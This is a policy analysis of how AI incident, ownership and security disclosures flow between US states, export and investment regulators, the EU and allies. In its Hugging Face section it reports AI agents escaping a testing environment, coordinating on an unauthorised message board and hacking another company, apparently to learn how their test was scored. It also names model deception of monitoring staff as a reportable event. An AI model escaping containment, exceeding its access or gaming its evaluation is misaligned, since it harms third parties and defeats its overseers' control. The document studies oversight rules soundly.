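If a developer concludes on 1 March 2027 that its model has deceived the staff who monitor it, in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk, it must report this to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March. It probably must also report to Illinois by 4 March, since that state's law largely follows the other two.

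California and New York laws require developers that redact a published document to describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and to keep the full text for five years. Neither law requires them to send that text to the state. In Illinois, officials receive even the audit report in redacted form. State officials may therefore know no more about how a developer protects its weights than anyone who reads the company's website.

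### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model above that level poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must also keep technical documentation, including the computing power used in training, and provide it to the Commission's AI Office on request. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

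A voluntary Code of Practice lets developers show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a risk report on each model. They have two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

The Code counts the theft of model weights as a cybersecurity breach, even if nobody has been hurt. If hackers copied an American company's weights in 2027, the company could therefore have to tell the EU within five days without having to report the theft to any American state. It might well call the FBI, but the transparency laws would not require it to.

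### Two bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would close this gap. The version introduced on 23 July drops the injury condition, so developers would have to report unauthorised access to weights and loss of control even if no one was injured. They would have 72 hours to report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and would also have to send the Under Secretary unredacted copies of the documents they publish.

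The bill would place these reports in the same department as BIS, though it mentions neither BIS nor CFIUS. It would limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and it leaves open whether an export enforcement officer would qualify. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety measures at least every six months.

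The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The original version would have displaced the three state laws, which are named in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. On 19 November, Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, released a summary of her revision, which would spare stricter state laws. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full revised text was not yet public. If the 72-hour reporting deadline remains, it would probably replace California's 15-day deadline, while New York's would already match.

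The American AI Security Act would require developers to let the National Security Agency examine covered models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. MeriTalk reports that the review would last 30 days, extendable by another 30, and that developers could generally deploy a model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. They could also deploy if the government missed its deadline. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the bill on 10 November, and it is before the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

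If this Congress does not pass the two bills before it ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for frontier safety legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain under a Republican president (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

### Which disclosures BIS and CFIUS could use

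The table sorts the disclosures by how useful they are likely to be to each agency, a judgement based on the agencies' current work. For example, a BIS officer investigating smuggled chips does not need to know which languages a model supports.

| Disclosure | Who receives it now | Use to BIS | Use to CFIUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | EU AI Office; US states only if it causes death or injury | Could use, to trace and restrict the recipient | Could use, if a foreign investor may be involved |
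| Owners of a developer | New York, from 2027 | Little use | Could use, to find deals nobody has filed |
| How a developer protects its weights | The public, with redactions | Could use, if it controls weights again | Has it for companies that file a full notice; could use it for others |
| Exact training compute | EU AI Office, on request | No use for classification; could use to check chip records | Little use |
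| Tests for dangerous capabilities | The public, in summary | Has the summary; could use the details | Has the summary; could use the details |
| Audit of internal controls | Illinois and the public, redacted, from 2028 | Little use | Could use, to check a mitigation agreement |
| Risks from internal use, including deception | State offices, in confidence | Almost no use | No use in most deals |
| Languages, release date and contact details | The public | No use | No use |

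**Stolen weights.** Suppose hackers copy a developer's weights to a server in Shenzhen. BIS could not get the file back, but whoever holds it needs advanced chips to serve the model to many users. BIS could add that organisation to the Entity List, warn chip suppliers and look for it among the customers of foreign data centres. BIS would need to act quickly, because the thief may rent computing power within days. It would also need to know where the copy went and which accounts or servers the hackers used, and California's short form asks for neither.

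Although BIS no longer controls model weights, stealing them would still break other laws, and BIS can restrict a foreign organisation that acts against American security interests. A theft report would therefore help BIS enforce the chip controls.

**Ownership.** New York's list of owners could help CFIUS find small foreign stakes in frontier developers. Most of these stakes need no CFIUS filing now that the weights classification is gone. A large developer must file the list before it can operate a frontier model in the state. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the list must include everyone who owns at least 5 per cent or did so in the previous five years. The Singapore fund with an 8 per cent stake would be on it. The developer must renew the filing every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.

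CFIUS could compare the list with its own filings and ask about investors it did not recognise. But the statute does not require the list to show whether an investor has a board seat, an observer or access to technical information, and these rights often decide whether CFIUS has jurisdiction. A fund with a 4 per cent stake and an observer seat would not appear. For a publicly traded developer, the list covers only owners of 50 per cent or more. This gap matters little to CFIUS, because federal securities law already requires holders of more than 5 per cent of a listed company's voting shares to disclose their stakes.

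**Security plans.** When a foreign investor files a full notice, CFIUS already receives a description of the American company's computer security. The security plans in a developer's published framework would help officials decide whether to pursue a deal that nobody had filed, and could show that a proposed mitigation measure repeated something the developer already did. The redacted passages would be most useful for both purposes, and CFIUS can ask the company for them once it has opened a case.

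**Training compute.** A company that files as a frontier developer reveals that it has passed 10^26 operations, but the state laws do not require it to report the total. No export classification has depended on that figure since BIS dropped its control on weights.

The figure could still help BIS check its chip records. If a Chinese developer offered a model in California and published a report there as a frontier developer, BIS would know that the company had run the equivalent of 10,000 H100s for nearly four months, and could ask how it had obtained them. But a company with smuggled chips would have good reason to claim that its model fell below the threshold, and California could not easily disprove this.

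BIS could use detailed capability test results to decide whether to restrict a model's export, and CFIUS could use them to judge what a foreign board observer might learn. Both agencies can already read the published summaries. The detailed results would be harder to obtain because a developer might expect officials to use them to justify restricting its model.

### Which facts would help a safety regulator

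State regulators rely largely on developers to identify themselves. A company that has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model may not disclose it, and a state office has no register of large computing clusters to check. Records of who holds enough chips for such a training run would give the office a list of companies to question. BIS's monthly reports would help with American-owned data centres in Malaysia or Singapore, but they omit chips that never leave the United States, where many frontier developers train their models.

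CFIUS could give officials who enforce transparency laws facts about a developer's security. For example, an auditor appointed under a mitigation agreement might find that hundreds of employees can download a developer's weights, although its published framework promised access for only a few dozen. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework, so the audit could support a case. But CFIUS has strict secrecy rules, and a company might resist audits more if it expected the results to reach a state prosecutor.

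Warnings about foreign theft would be useful more often. If BIS or the intelligence agencies told a state office that a group was trying to steal weights from American developers, the office could ask whether the developers' security plans covered the group's methods. The developers should hear first, because they can change their defences the same day. Most other export and investment facts, such as product codes or the price of a deal, would be of almost no use to a safety regulator.

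### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, quotes the company's description of it as an "unprecedented cyber incident". METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, each a running copy of a model, had communicated on a message board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test.

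There is a reasonable case that OpenAI had to report the incident under California's law, the only one of the three state laws in force. The reported facts do not include a death, an injury or $1 billion in damage, so only the category for deception could apply. The agents had got round controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI could argue that breaking out of a test environment is different from deceiving the developer, and that the agents were taking part in a hacking test. But the exception for tests covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior", and a hacking test is normally designed to elicit attacks on its own targets, not an escape. California's definition of catastrophic risk also includes autonomous hacking.

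| Rule | Did it apply in July 2026? | Who had to hear, and when |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, but only the deception category fits | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery |
| New York RAISE Act | No, not until January 2027 | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, not until January 2027 | Nobody |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Unclear | AI Office, within five days if it was a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code |
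| Anthropic's promise to Commerce | No, OpenAI was not a party | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act | No, still a bill | Would have been the Commerce Department, within 72 hours |

The European answer depends partly on whether OpenAI had already put the models on the EU market, because the AI Act generally excludes research and testing before that point. The Commission also could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August.

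No mandatory reporting list included BIS or CFIUS. California may pass an incident report to the federal government but does not have to. If the same incident had happened at Anthropic, the company's June commitments might have required it to report to the federal government, depending on whether "malicious activity" includes an attack by the company's own model. OpenAI informed everyone, including BIS, through a public disclosure, but it chose when to do so.

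BIS would have had limited use for an earlier report. The known facts involve no foreign buyer, diverted chip or stolen weights, and CFIUS would have had no investor to examine. Hugging Face and the federal cybersecurity agencies needed the warning much more. An export official would have been most interested to learn that OpenAI's models could break into another company's systems without human direction, and might then have considered restricting the models.

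Within days, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed letting the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against dangerous AI systems. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from Lieu's office, describes other lawmakers calling for mandatory incident reports and testing. Moran had earlier drafted a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which would send developers' reports to the Secretary of Commerce.

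### The 2024 plan to report training runs to BIS

BIS almost began receiving safety reports two years earlier. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require developers of powerful models to report regularly on their training plans, the ownership and protection of model weights, and the results of tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. Owners of large computing clusters would also have to report the clusters' location and total computing power, according to Steptoe's *Artificial Intelligence and the Landscape of US National Security Law* (2024).

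In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule to carry this out. American companies would report every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. The rule would also cover clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second with very fast connections between the chips. Such a cluster would need roughly 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, and could reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days if the chips never idled. BIS would then send follow-up questions, which companies would have 30 days to answer. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to meet the thresholds at first.

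The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from companies to assess the industries that national defence depends on. BIS already used this power to survey manufacturers. BIS did not need to show that anyone was exporting anything, so the rule could cover training runs and clusters inside the United States, which its export powers do not cover well.

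Opponents argued that Congress had meant the act for defence supplies and emergencies, and that requiring routine reports on commercial software stretched it too far. Companies worried that leaks of their test results and training plans would help competitors or foreign spies, and some thought quarterly reports were too frequent. The small number of companies involved partly offset the concern about burden but made the worry about secrecy more serious, because a single leak could expose the plans of much of the industry.

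President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finalized the rule the order called for. A later administration could still use the Defense Production Act. If the rule had taken effect, BIS could have compared the size of a training run with the chips a company owned. It would also have held developers' test results while deciding which technologies to restrict, and companies now worry about one agency doing both.

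### Whether security uses would make developers less candid

If safety reports reached BIS, other developers would have the same reason to underreport that Anthropic has under its June promise. Developers decide, at least at first, whether an event meets the legal definition of an incident, and phrases such as "materially increased catastrophic risk" leave room for judgement. A company could also meet the reporting requirement with a few bland lines. Safety officials and BIS would then both learn less.

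Recent events give companies reason to worry about reporting problems. In June the government restricted Anthropic's models within days of learning that researchers had found a way round their safeguards. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. Nobody knows whether either case has led a developer to withhold a report, because withheld reports leave little trace.

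Reporting is compulsory and the laws forbid materially false or misleading statements, but the penalties are too small to guarantee compliance. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than a day's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. That company would lose about $25 million if a government order stopped all its sales for 18 days, the length of the June restrictions. A company that thought only about money might risk the penalty if it expected a report to lead to such an order.

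Companies also know that they may not be able to keep an incident secret. The June dispute began with researchers at Amazon, and SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers to a federal authority. If officials learned of a problem from someone else, the company's silence would strengthen the case for a restriction. Protecting employees therefore makes coordination safer. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version of the FRONTIER Act, criticizes the bill for lacking whistleblower protections, which an earlier draft included.

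Other industries have kept reporting honest by limiting how officials may use the reports. American pilots can report their mistakes to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use the reports to punish pilots. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act prevents governments from using the threat information a company shares to regulate its lawful activities. According to Roll Call, the June draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of would have extended that law.

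A similar limit would work better for a company's mistakes than for a dangerous model. A regulator can forgive a pilot who reports flying at the wrong altitude because the danger has passed. If a developer reports that its released model can help someone make a biological weapon, the danger continues, and officials could not reasonably promise to ignore it. They could promise not to fine the company for what it reported promptly, but keep the power to restrict the model.

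The FRONTIER Act would instead make the power to restrict models more predictable. An outside assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, so a safety assessment could lead directly to a suspension. The Secretary would have to follow set procedures, under which a first order would last at most 45 days and the developer could request a hearing where the Secretary had to justify it. Other federal officials could restrict a model over such a risk only through these procedures.

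That protection has a large gap. In June Commerce based its order partly on the danger that foreign military intelligence services would use Anthropic's models, which is a separate ground from catastrophic risk. Commerce could probably still send a letter on that ground under export law. A developer could ask a court to block the letter by arguing that the real concern was a catastrophic cyberattack, but it might not succeed. Developers would have more confidence if Congress applied the same procedures to any export restriction that relied on a safety report.

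The risk to candour is greatest for reports on capability tests and failed safeguards, because they are evidence that a model is dangerous. Ownership lists contain no such evidence, and a developer gains little by hiding a large shareholder whom tax and company records may reveal anyway. A developer that reports stolen weights is the victim of a crime and may want the government's help, though it may fear that officials will blame its security. BIS and CFIUS could therefore start with theft reports and ownership lists, which would fill gaps in what they know and give developers the least reason to hold back.

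## What agencies may lawfully pass to each other and to foreign governments

BIS can act on a report of stolen model weights only if the office that receives the report is allowed to pass it on. American law generally keeps company filings confidential, with exceptions called legal gateways that let an agency disclose them to a particular kind of recipient, often for a particular purpose. Congress has created gateways for sharing CFIUS filings and outbound investment notifications with allied governments. It has not written an equivalent into the confidentiality rules for export licensing files, where the legal position is less certain. Officials also appear to share less than the law allows.

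### CFIUS filings

The CFIUS statute protects everything that the parties to a deal file. CFIUS interprets this protection broadly and keeps secret its own memos, the terms of mitigation agreements, the outcomes of reviews, withdrawn and rejected cases, and what companies tell officials who ask about unfiled deals. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, unlawful disclosure can lead to fines and imprisonment. The committee depends on this secrecy because most filings are voluntary, and companies might not file if rivals could learn of their plans.

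The U.S. Code allows CFIUS material to be disclosed to Congress, in administrative or judicial proceedings, and to third parties with the consent of the parties involved. Another exception allows disclosure to any domestic governmental entity and to any governmental entity of a United States "ally or partner". Under this exception, the information must be important to the committee's national security work, the disclosure may go only as far as national security requires, and the recipient must meet suitable confidentiality rules. Only the Treasury Secretary, who chairs the committee, can authorise such disclosures. The statute does not define "ally or partner", so in practice the Secretary also decides which countries qualify.

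Suppose CFIUS learns from the Singapore fund's filing that a Chinese company holds 30 per cent of the fund, and that the fund is also bidding for a British chip designer. The Treasury Secretary could warn the British government, but the Commerce Department, which would have the same file because it sits on the committee, could not do so on its own authority. British officials would have to keep the information confidential, but the statute does not specify how they could use it, so the Treasury would need to set those limits when it sent the file. Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives ministers a legal basis for sharing what they know about the fund in reply.

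The term "domestic governmental entity" seems to include American states. Tarbert (2020), a former assistant secretary of the Treasury, reads it that way in *Modernizing CFIUS*. The Treasury could therefore tell California's emergency office that a foreign investor was trying to reach a developer's weights. The Treasury would have more difficulty sending the state's attorney general an audit showing that the developer had broken its own safety framework, because the purpose would be to enforce a state law. The state could point out that the exception for administrative and judicial proceedings is not limited to federal ones, but the developer would probably challenge the disclosure in court.

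### The formal exchange with allies

In 2018 Congress added that the chair of CFIUS "should establish a formal process" for exchanging information with allies. The process is meant to include regular meetings, and to help governments respond in similar ways to risky trends in investment and technology and share information about particular technologies and the companies buying them. The word "should" leaves both the creation and the design of the process to the chair's discretion, although Tarbert describes it as a requirement. The Treasury Secretary, who chairs CFIUS, would therefore not break the law by never setting one up.

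The public record does not show that the process exists. CFIUS does not mention a formal exchange in its summary of its international work in 2025. Some information is shared less formally. The Treasury first chose Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom as countries whose investors would get lighter treatment, partly because they already shared intelligence closely with the United States, according to Tarbert. But Kilcrease (2023), in *The Role of Investment Security in Addressing China’s Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, testified that even with the closest partners, sharing the details of particular deals "does not happen regularly". The Treasury may have changed its practice since then without announcing it.

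### Outbound investment notifications

Congress copied the CFIUS information-sharing provision almost word for word into the outbound investment statute of December 2025. The U.S. Code's *Exemption From Disclosure* section lets the Treasury Secretary share notifications with other American agencies and allied governments on the same conditions. The Secretary may also publish information, including anonymised data, if that serves national security. Under the sharing provision, the Treasury could tell BIS which Chinese start-ups had reported large training runs.

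Dechert expects the Treasury to issue regulations under the new statute by about March 2027. Until then the existing rules remain in force, and they allow similar sharing. The law therefore does not prevent these notifications from reaching export officials, or British or Japanese officials.

### Export licensing files

The *Enforcement* section of the U.S. export control statute bars BIS from publicly releasing licence applications, its decisions on them, classification requests and evidence from investigations, unless the Commerce Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. The same rule covers what companies submit under a reporting requirement, which would include the monthly reports on chip sales to Malaysia and Singapore.

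The Justice Department's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act*, an opinion on an earlier export law, concludes that Congress meant the confidentiality clause to stop disclosure to the public, not to other federal agencies. The current statute goes further by requiring federal officials who help run export controls to give enforcement agencies any information relevant to enforcement, as long as this does not expose intelligence or police sources. BIS may share licensing information case by case with agencies that have no enforcement role. Tax returns and census records have their own, stricter rules.

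This duty to share may conflict with the CFIUS statute. A Commerce official might learn from a CFIUS notice that the American company has been shipping chips to China without a licence. The export statute would direct the official to tell enforcement officers, but the CFIUS statute allows only the Treasury Secretary to authorise disclosure to another government body. Congress passed both provisions in the same defence act in 2018 and did not say which one prevails. A clause that preserves other federal enforcement powers favours the export statute, but a careful official would still ask the Treasury first, and the company could go on shipping while the Treasury considered the request. The Treasury could avoid this delay by authorising the disclosure of evidence of export violations in advance.

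Congress lets the agencies that identify emerging technologies for export control use information from CFIUS cases, as Tarbert notes. If several foreign funds tried to buy stakes in companies with the same unlisted technology, BIS could consider that pattern when deciding whether to control the technology.

The chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee can request any licence file, and a separate provision of the U.S. Code requires reports to Congress that identify individual applicants, their customers and the decisions on their applications. A committee may not release information that a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee finds that withholding it would be against the national interest.

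### Sending export files abroad

The confidentiality rules for export files have no provision specifically for sharing them with foreign governments, but they do not forbid it. They protect information "obtained or furnished in connection with any international agreement", which suggests that Congress expected BIS to exchange some information with other countries. The Commerce Secretary could also allow a particular release by deciding that it served the national interest.

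Officials need to be sure of their authority because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets or confidential business information unless another law authorises it. The penalty is up to a year in prison, a fine or both, and the employee loses their job. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted that a regulation can provide the authority if Congress gave the agency power to issue it. The information-sharing provisions in the CFIUS and outbound statutes easily meet this standard. A BIS officer who sent a Dutch counterpart a list of chip buyers without the Secretary's approval, a regulation or an agreement to rely on would risk these penalties.

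Under *Chrysler*, a company that objects to a disclosure can ask a court to review it under the Administrative Procedure Act. But Congress exempted most of BIS's export control work from that law, so a chip supplier might have few ways to stop Commerce from sending its sales records abroad. This makes sharing easier for officials, but it also gives companies another reason to submit only what they must.

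American law on chemical weapons shows how Congress can remove the doubt. Companies report their chemical production so that the United States can meet its treaty obligations. The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* section exempts those reports from public access but explicitly permits disclosure to the Technical Secretariat, the international staff who carry out inspections under the treaty.

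It is less clear which law protects the reports that Anthropic promised in June. If Commerce receives them as part of its export control work, the export statute's protection probably applies. If they go to CAISI, the department's testing centre, as voluntary submissions, Anthropic would have to rely on the Trade Secrets Act and freedom of information law's general exemption for confidential business information. The published terms leave this open, but Commerce and Anthropic could settle it by stating in writing which law covers the reports and which agencies and governments may receive them.

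### Classified material

CFIUS files often contain intelligence as well as company documents, since the Director of National Intelligence usually analyses the threat that a deal poses. The provision for sharing with allied governments covers what the companies filed, but a classified analysis must also meet the rules on classified information. Officials within the government need a security clearance and a work-related reason to see it. The agency that supplied the intelligence can require others to get its permission before passing it on. Release to a foreign government must also comply with a separate disclosure policy and usually depends on a security agreement between the two countries.

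Officials often get round this by writing a short unclassified version. For the Singapore fund, the Treasury could tell Britain who owned it without saying how American intelligence had learned the owner's intentions. The British would then have to judge the warning without seeing the evidence. Congress recognised in December 2025 that release to other countries needed attention, and the U.S. Code now includes a requirement for a framework to reform technology transfer and foreign disclosure policies.

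### Reports held by the states and the European Union

California's SB 53 allows the state's attorney general and emergency office to send the federal government incident reports and reports from employees the law protects as whistleblowers. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's own cybersecurity. The law lets them choose the federal agency, so they could send a report of stolen model weights to BIS, the FBI or both.

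The provision does not cover foreign governments or the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, which only state staff with a specific need may read. It also does not control what a federal agency does with a report it receives. The state's public records exemption would not bind the agency, which would have to apply federal law to a request for the report. The agency could probably withhold confidential business information, but a developer would still want the state to mark sensitive passages before sending the report.

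Sending information from BIS to a state is more difficult, because the export statute's provision for case-by-case sharing covers only federal agencies. BIS could still warn California that a hacking group was targeting developers, provided the warning contained no classified information or confidential company information. BIS would probably need a decision from the Commerce Secretary to share a licence file.

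In the European Union, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the act to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information. Officials may ask only for what they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries only if they have concluded an arrangement with them that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

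If a developer reported stolen weights to the EU's AI Office, the office would need to check whether an arrangement covered the receiving US agency before sending the report to Washington. BIS probably counts as a regulator, but CAISI tests models and does not regulate anyone, so the provision may not cover it. Article 78 does not affect the exchange of warnings between authorities or duties to provide information under criminal law, so the AI Office might be able to issue a general alert or help a police investigation before anyone had negotiated an arrangement.

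### The EU's mechanism for screening investments

European governments already exchange details of live investment cases. Since October 2020, a member state that screens a foreign investment has had to notify the Commission and the other members. The notice describes the investor's owners, the value of the deal, the source of the money and the countries where both companies do business. The other governments can comment, and the Commission can give an opinion, generally within 35 days. The state screening the deal must consider their views, but it makes the decision.

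If the Singapore fund bid for a French AI company with a laboratory in Berlin, France would give notice of the deal, and Germany could explain what the laboratory worked on but could not block the sale. Governments may use the information only for the purpose for which they requested it, so German export officials could not use the notice as a general source of leads. The regulation lets the Commission and member states cooperate with screening authorities outside the EU, but does not give those authorities access to the notices.

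In December 2025 the Council and the European Parliament agreed on a replacement for the EU's investment screening regulation. It will require every member state to screen investments in certain sectors, including semiconductors and AI. It will also cover investors based in the EU but controlled from outside it. The new rules will apply 18 months after they enter into force, and more AI deals should then enter the information exchange. National governments will still make the final decisions, and the notices will still contain little about the safety of a company's models.

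### Refused licences and enforcement groups

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries that keep common lists of controlled weapons and dual-use goods. When a member refuses a licence to export a listed item to a non-member, it informs the others. For sensitive items, it sends a notice of each refusal within 60 days, naming the buyer and giving the reason. For other dual-use items, it sends a summary twice a year. Another member may still approve the same sale, but it must tell the group if the item is sensitive. Officials can use the notices to recognise buyers who have been refused in another country.

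The Wassenaar Arrangement is much less useful for AI chips. The United States created its 3A090 classification on its own, so members do not have to report refusals under it. Russia is also a member, which makes other governments cautious about what they circulate. Members treat refusal notices as confidential diplomatic communications, and the notices do not cover who rents computing power or what a model can do. The EU has a stronger rule for its own members. Before approving an export, they must consult any member government that has recently refused an essentially identical one.

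Smaller groups of allies also cooperate on enforcement. Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States formed the Export Enforcement Five in 2023, and the United States set up a similar network with Japan and South Korea in 2024 to protect sensitive technology. Their public announcements describe exchanges of leads, methods and information about smuggling. For example, British officers might warn BIS that a freight company was sending chips to a Hong Kong address it had used for other restricted goods. The announcements do not promise access to licence files or investment cases. Investigators who need evidence for a trial generally must request it formally under a legal assistance treaty, which takes longer than sharing a lead.

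### Joint testing and the assessment of Kimi K3

AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States exchange information about what models can do. In 2024, when CAISI had a different name, they agreed to cooperate on testing. In July 2026 they jointly tested Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results a week after the model's release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that Moonshot had not yet released the weights.

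The testers gave Kimi K3 41 known weaknesses in a widely used piece of browser software and measured how far it got in exploiting them. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2 per cent, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. The best earlier open-weight model had scored 24 per cent, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the American models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks.

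The testers also concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks without human help if someone gave it initial access and directed it to. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that nobody defended the simulated network, so the test was not fully realistic. The assessment would still help an export official judge how far a Chinese developer had come. CAISI added a comparison of American and Chinese models since early 2025.

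The assessment leaves out much that export and investment officials want to know. It does not name the American models, so readers cannot tell whether Mythos 5 was among them. The tests were run with safeguards off, so the scores do not show what an ordinary customer can do with those models. Capability tests like these cannot show which chips Moonshot used, where it got them or who owns the company. BIS would have to get those facts from its own records or from allied investigators.

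The two governments could publish their results on the Chinese model quickly because Moonshot had made it available to the public. They were not relying on a company's confidential filing, so they needed no gateway. AISI also planned to run further tests of its own once the weights were public, which would need nobody's permission. A joint test of an unreleased American model would require the developer to give both institutes access. The developer's agreements with them, together with the Trade Secrets Act on the American side, would govern what the institutes could tell each other.

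### Company consent and the model of merger review

A company can often solve the problem by consenting to the disclosure. The CFIUS and outbound statutes both allow officials to share information with the parties' consent, and a company is free to send its own CFIUS filing to another government. CFIUS asks the buyer and the seller to mark anything they want to keep from each other, so each would presumably have to consent to the release of its own documents, and the Singapore fund could not consent for the designer's chip plans.

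Competition authorities have used consent in this way for decades. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify large mergers to the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department. The act's ban on making these filings public is worded almost identically to the one in the CFIUS statute, but the act has no general gateway for sharing them with other governments. In 1985 two federal appeals courts held that the commission could not give merger filings even to state attorneys general. These rulings show why the gateway in the CFIUS statute matters. They could also weaken any argument by the Commerce Department that sending a licence file to an ally does not count as public disclosure.

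Merging companies sign waivers to get past this bar. A typical waiver lets one authority discuss the company's confidential information about a named deal with another. It usually excludes communications with lawyers, and each authority's own law protects the information it receives. The American agencies published a standard form in 2013. When Cisco bought the video-conferencing company Tandberg in 2010, waivers helped American and European officials compare their findings. The Justice Department then closed its investigation, partly because Cisco had promised the European Commission to make its products work with rivals' products.

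Merging companies sign confidentiality waivers because they want several authorities to approve the same deal at about the same time, without contradictory conditions. A fund that needs clearance from both CFIUS and the British government has the same incentive. A developer whose weights have been stolen also has reason to sign if foreign police might help recover or contain them. But a developer gains little by letting the U.S. government tell other governments that its safeguards have failed, and an investor who is hiding a Chinese owner will not agree to share the evidence.

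A company also cannot waive the rules on classified information or consent on behalf of its customers. If the file includes controlled chip designs, sending it abroad still needs export authorisation, though BIS has an exception for some transfers between governments. Waivers therefore work best for ordinary commercial information when the company wants something from both governments.

### Legal bars and reluctance

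Many of the obstacles are matters of choice or procedure. Kilcrease testified that the Treasury seldom shares CFIUS cases with allies because the Secretary has to approve it, and recommended that Congress let the Secretary delegate the decision to the deputy, who already works on most complex cases. The law permits the sharing, but approval takes a very senior official's time. The Treasury may also hold back for fear that companies will stop filing or that an ally would mishandle the information. Similarly, no confidentiality statute required Anthropic to keep Mythos 5.1 from British testers in September.

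Agencies can overcome some of this reluctance by agreeing in advance what they will share. In July 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Agriculture signed a memorandum committing them to share information better on foreign purchases of farmland. The Treasury would not need a new law to sign a similar memorandum with BIS on outbound investment notifications.

The table sorts the main transfers by what the law allows, whether or not officials make them. Entries marked as inferences depend on a reading of the statutes that no court is known to have tested.

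| Transfer | Legal position | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of an export violation, between federal enforcement agencies | Permitted, and generally required | Must protect intelligence and police sources |
| BIS licensing information to the Treasury | Permitted | Case by case |
| A company's own CFIUS filing, sent by the company to an ally | Permitted | No classified material; controlled technology needs export authorisation |
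| Results of tests on a publicly available foreign model | Permitted | No classified material |
| CFIUS filings to an allied government | Permitted with conditions | Treasury Secretary's approval, or the parties' consent |
| Outbound investment notifications to BIS or an ally | Permitted with conditions | Treasury Secretary's approval |
| BIS licensing files to an allied government | Permitted with conditions (inference) | Commerce Secretary's national interest decision, or other clear legal authority |
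| California incident reports to a federal agency | Permitted with conditions | State must weigh trade secret and security risks |
| Confidential reports from the EU's AI Office to an American regulator | Permitted with conditions | Confidentiality arrangement with the regulator |
| Classified threat analysis to an ally | Permitted with conditions | Foreign disclosure rules, and any limits set by the agency that supplied the intelligence |
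| CFIUS filings to an ally, sent by another member agency on its own authority | Barred | Only the Treasury Secretary can authorise it |
| CFIUS audits to a state, solely to enforce its AI safety law | Probably barred without consent (inference) | The purpose is not national security |
| American merger filings to a foreign authority | Barred without a waiver | No gateway in the merger notification law |
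| CFIUS filings to the public | Barred without consent, outside legal proceedings | Confidentiality clause in the CFIUS statute |

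## Drafting a sharing duty that does not defeat the controls

A sharing duty would require agencies to tell each other much of what they are already allowed to share. The main argument against it is that a government weakens its own controls by explaining them to allies. The argument has five premises: sharing shows adversaries where the thresholds lie, exposes the intelligence behind a refusal, creates more places for a leak, gives an ally's companies their rivals' trade secrets, and leads companies to tell officials less. Each premise is true of some information and false of the rest, so a drafter can use the premises to decide what the duty should cover.

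### A theft from a data centre in Japan

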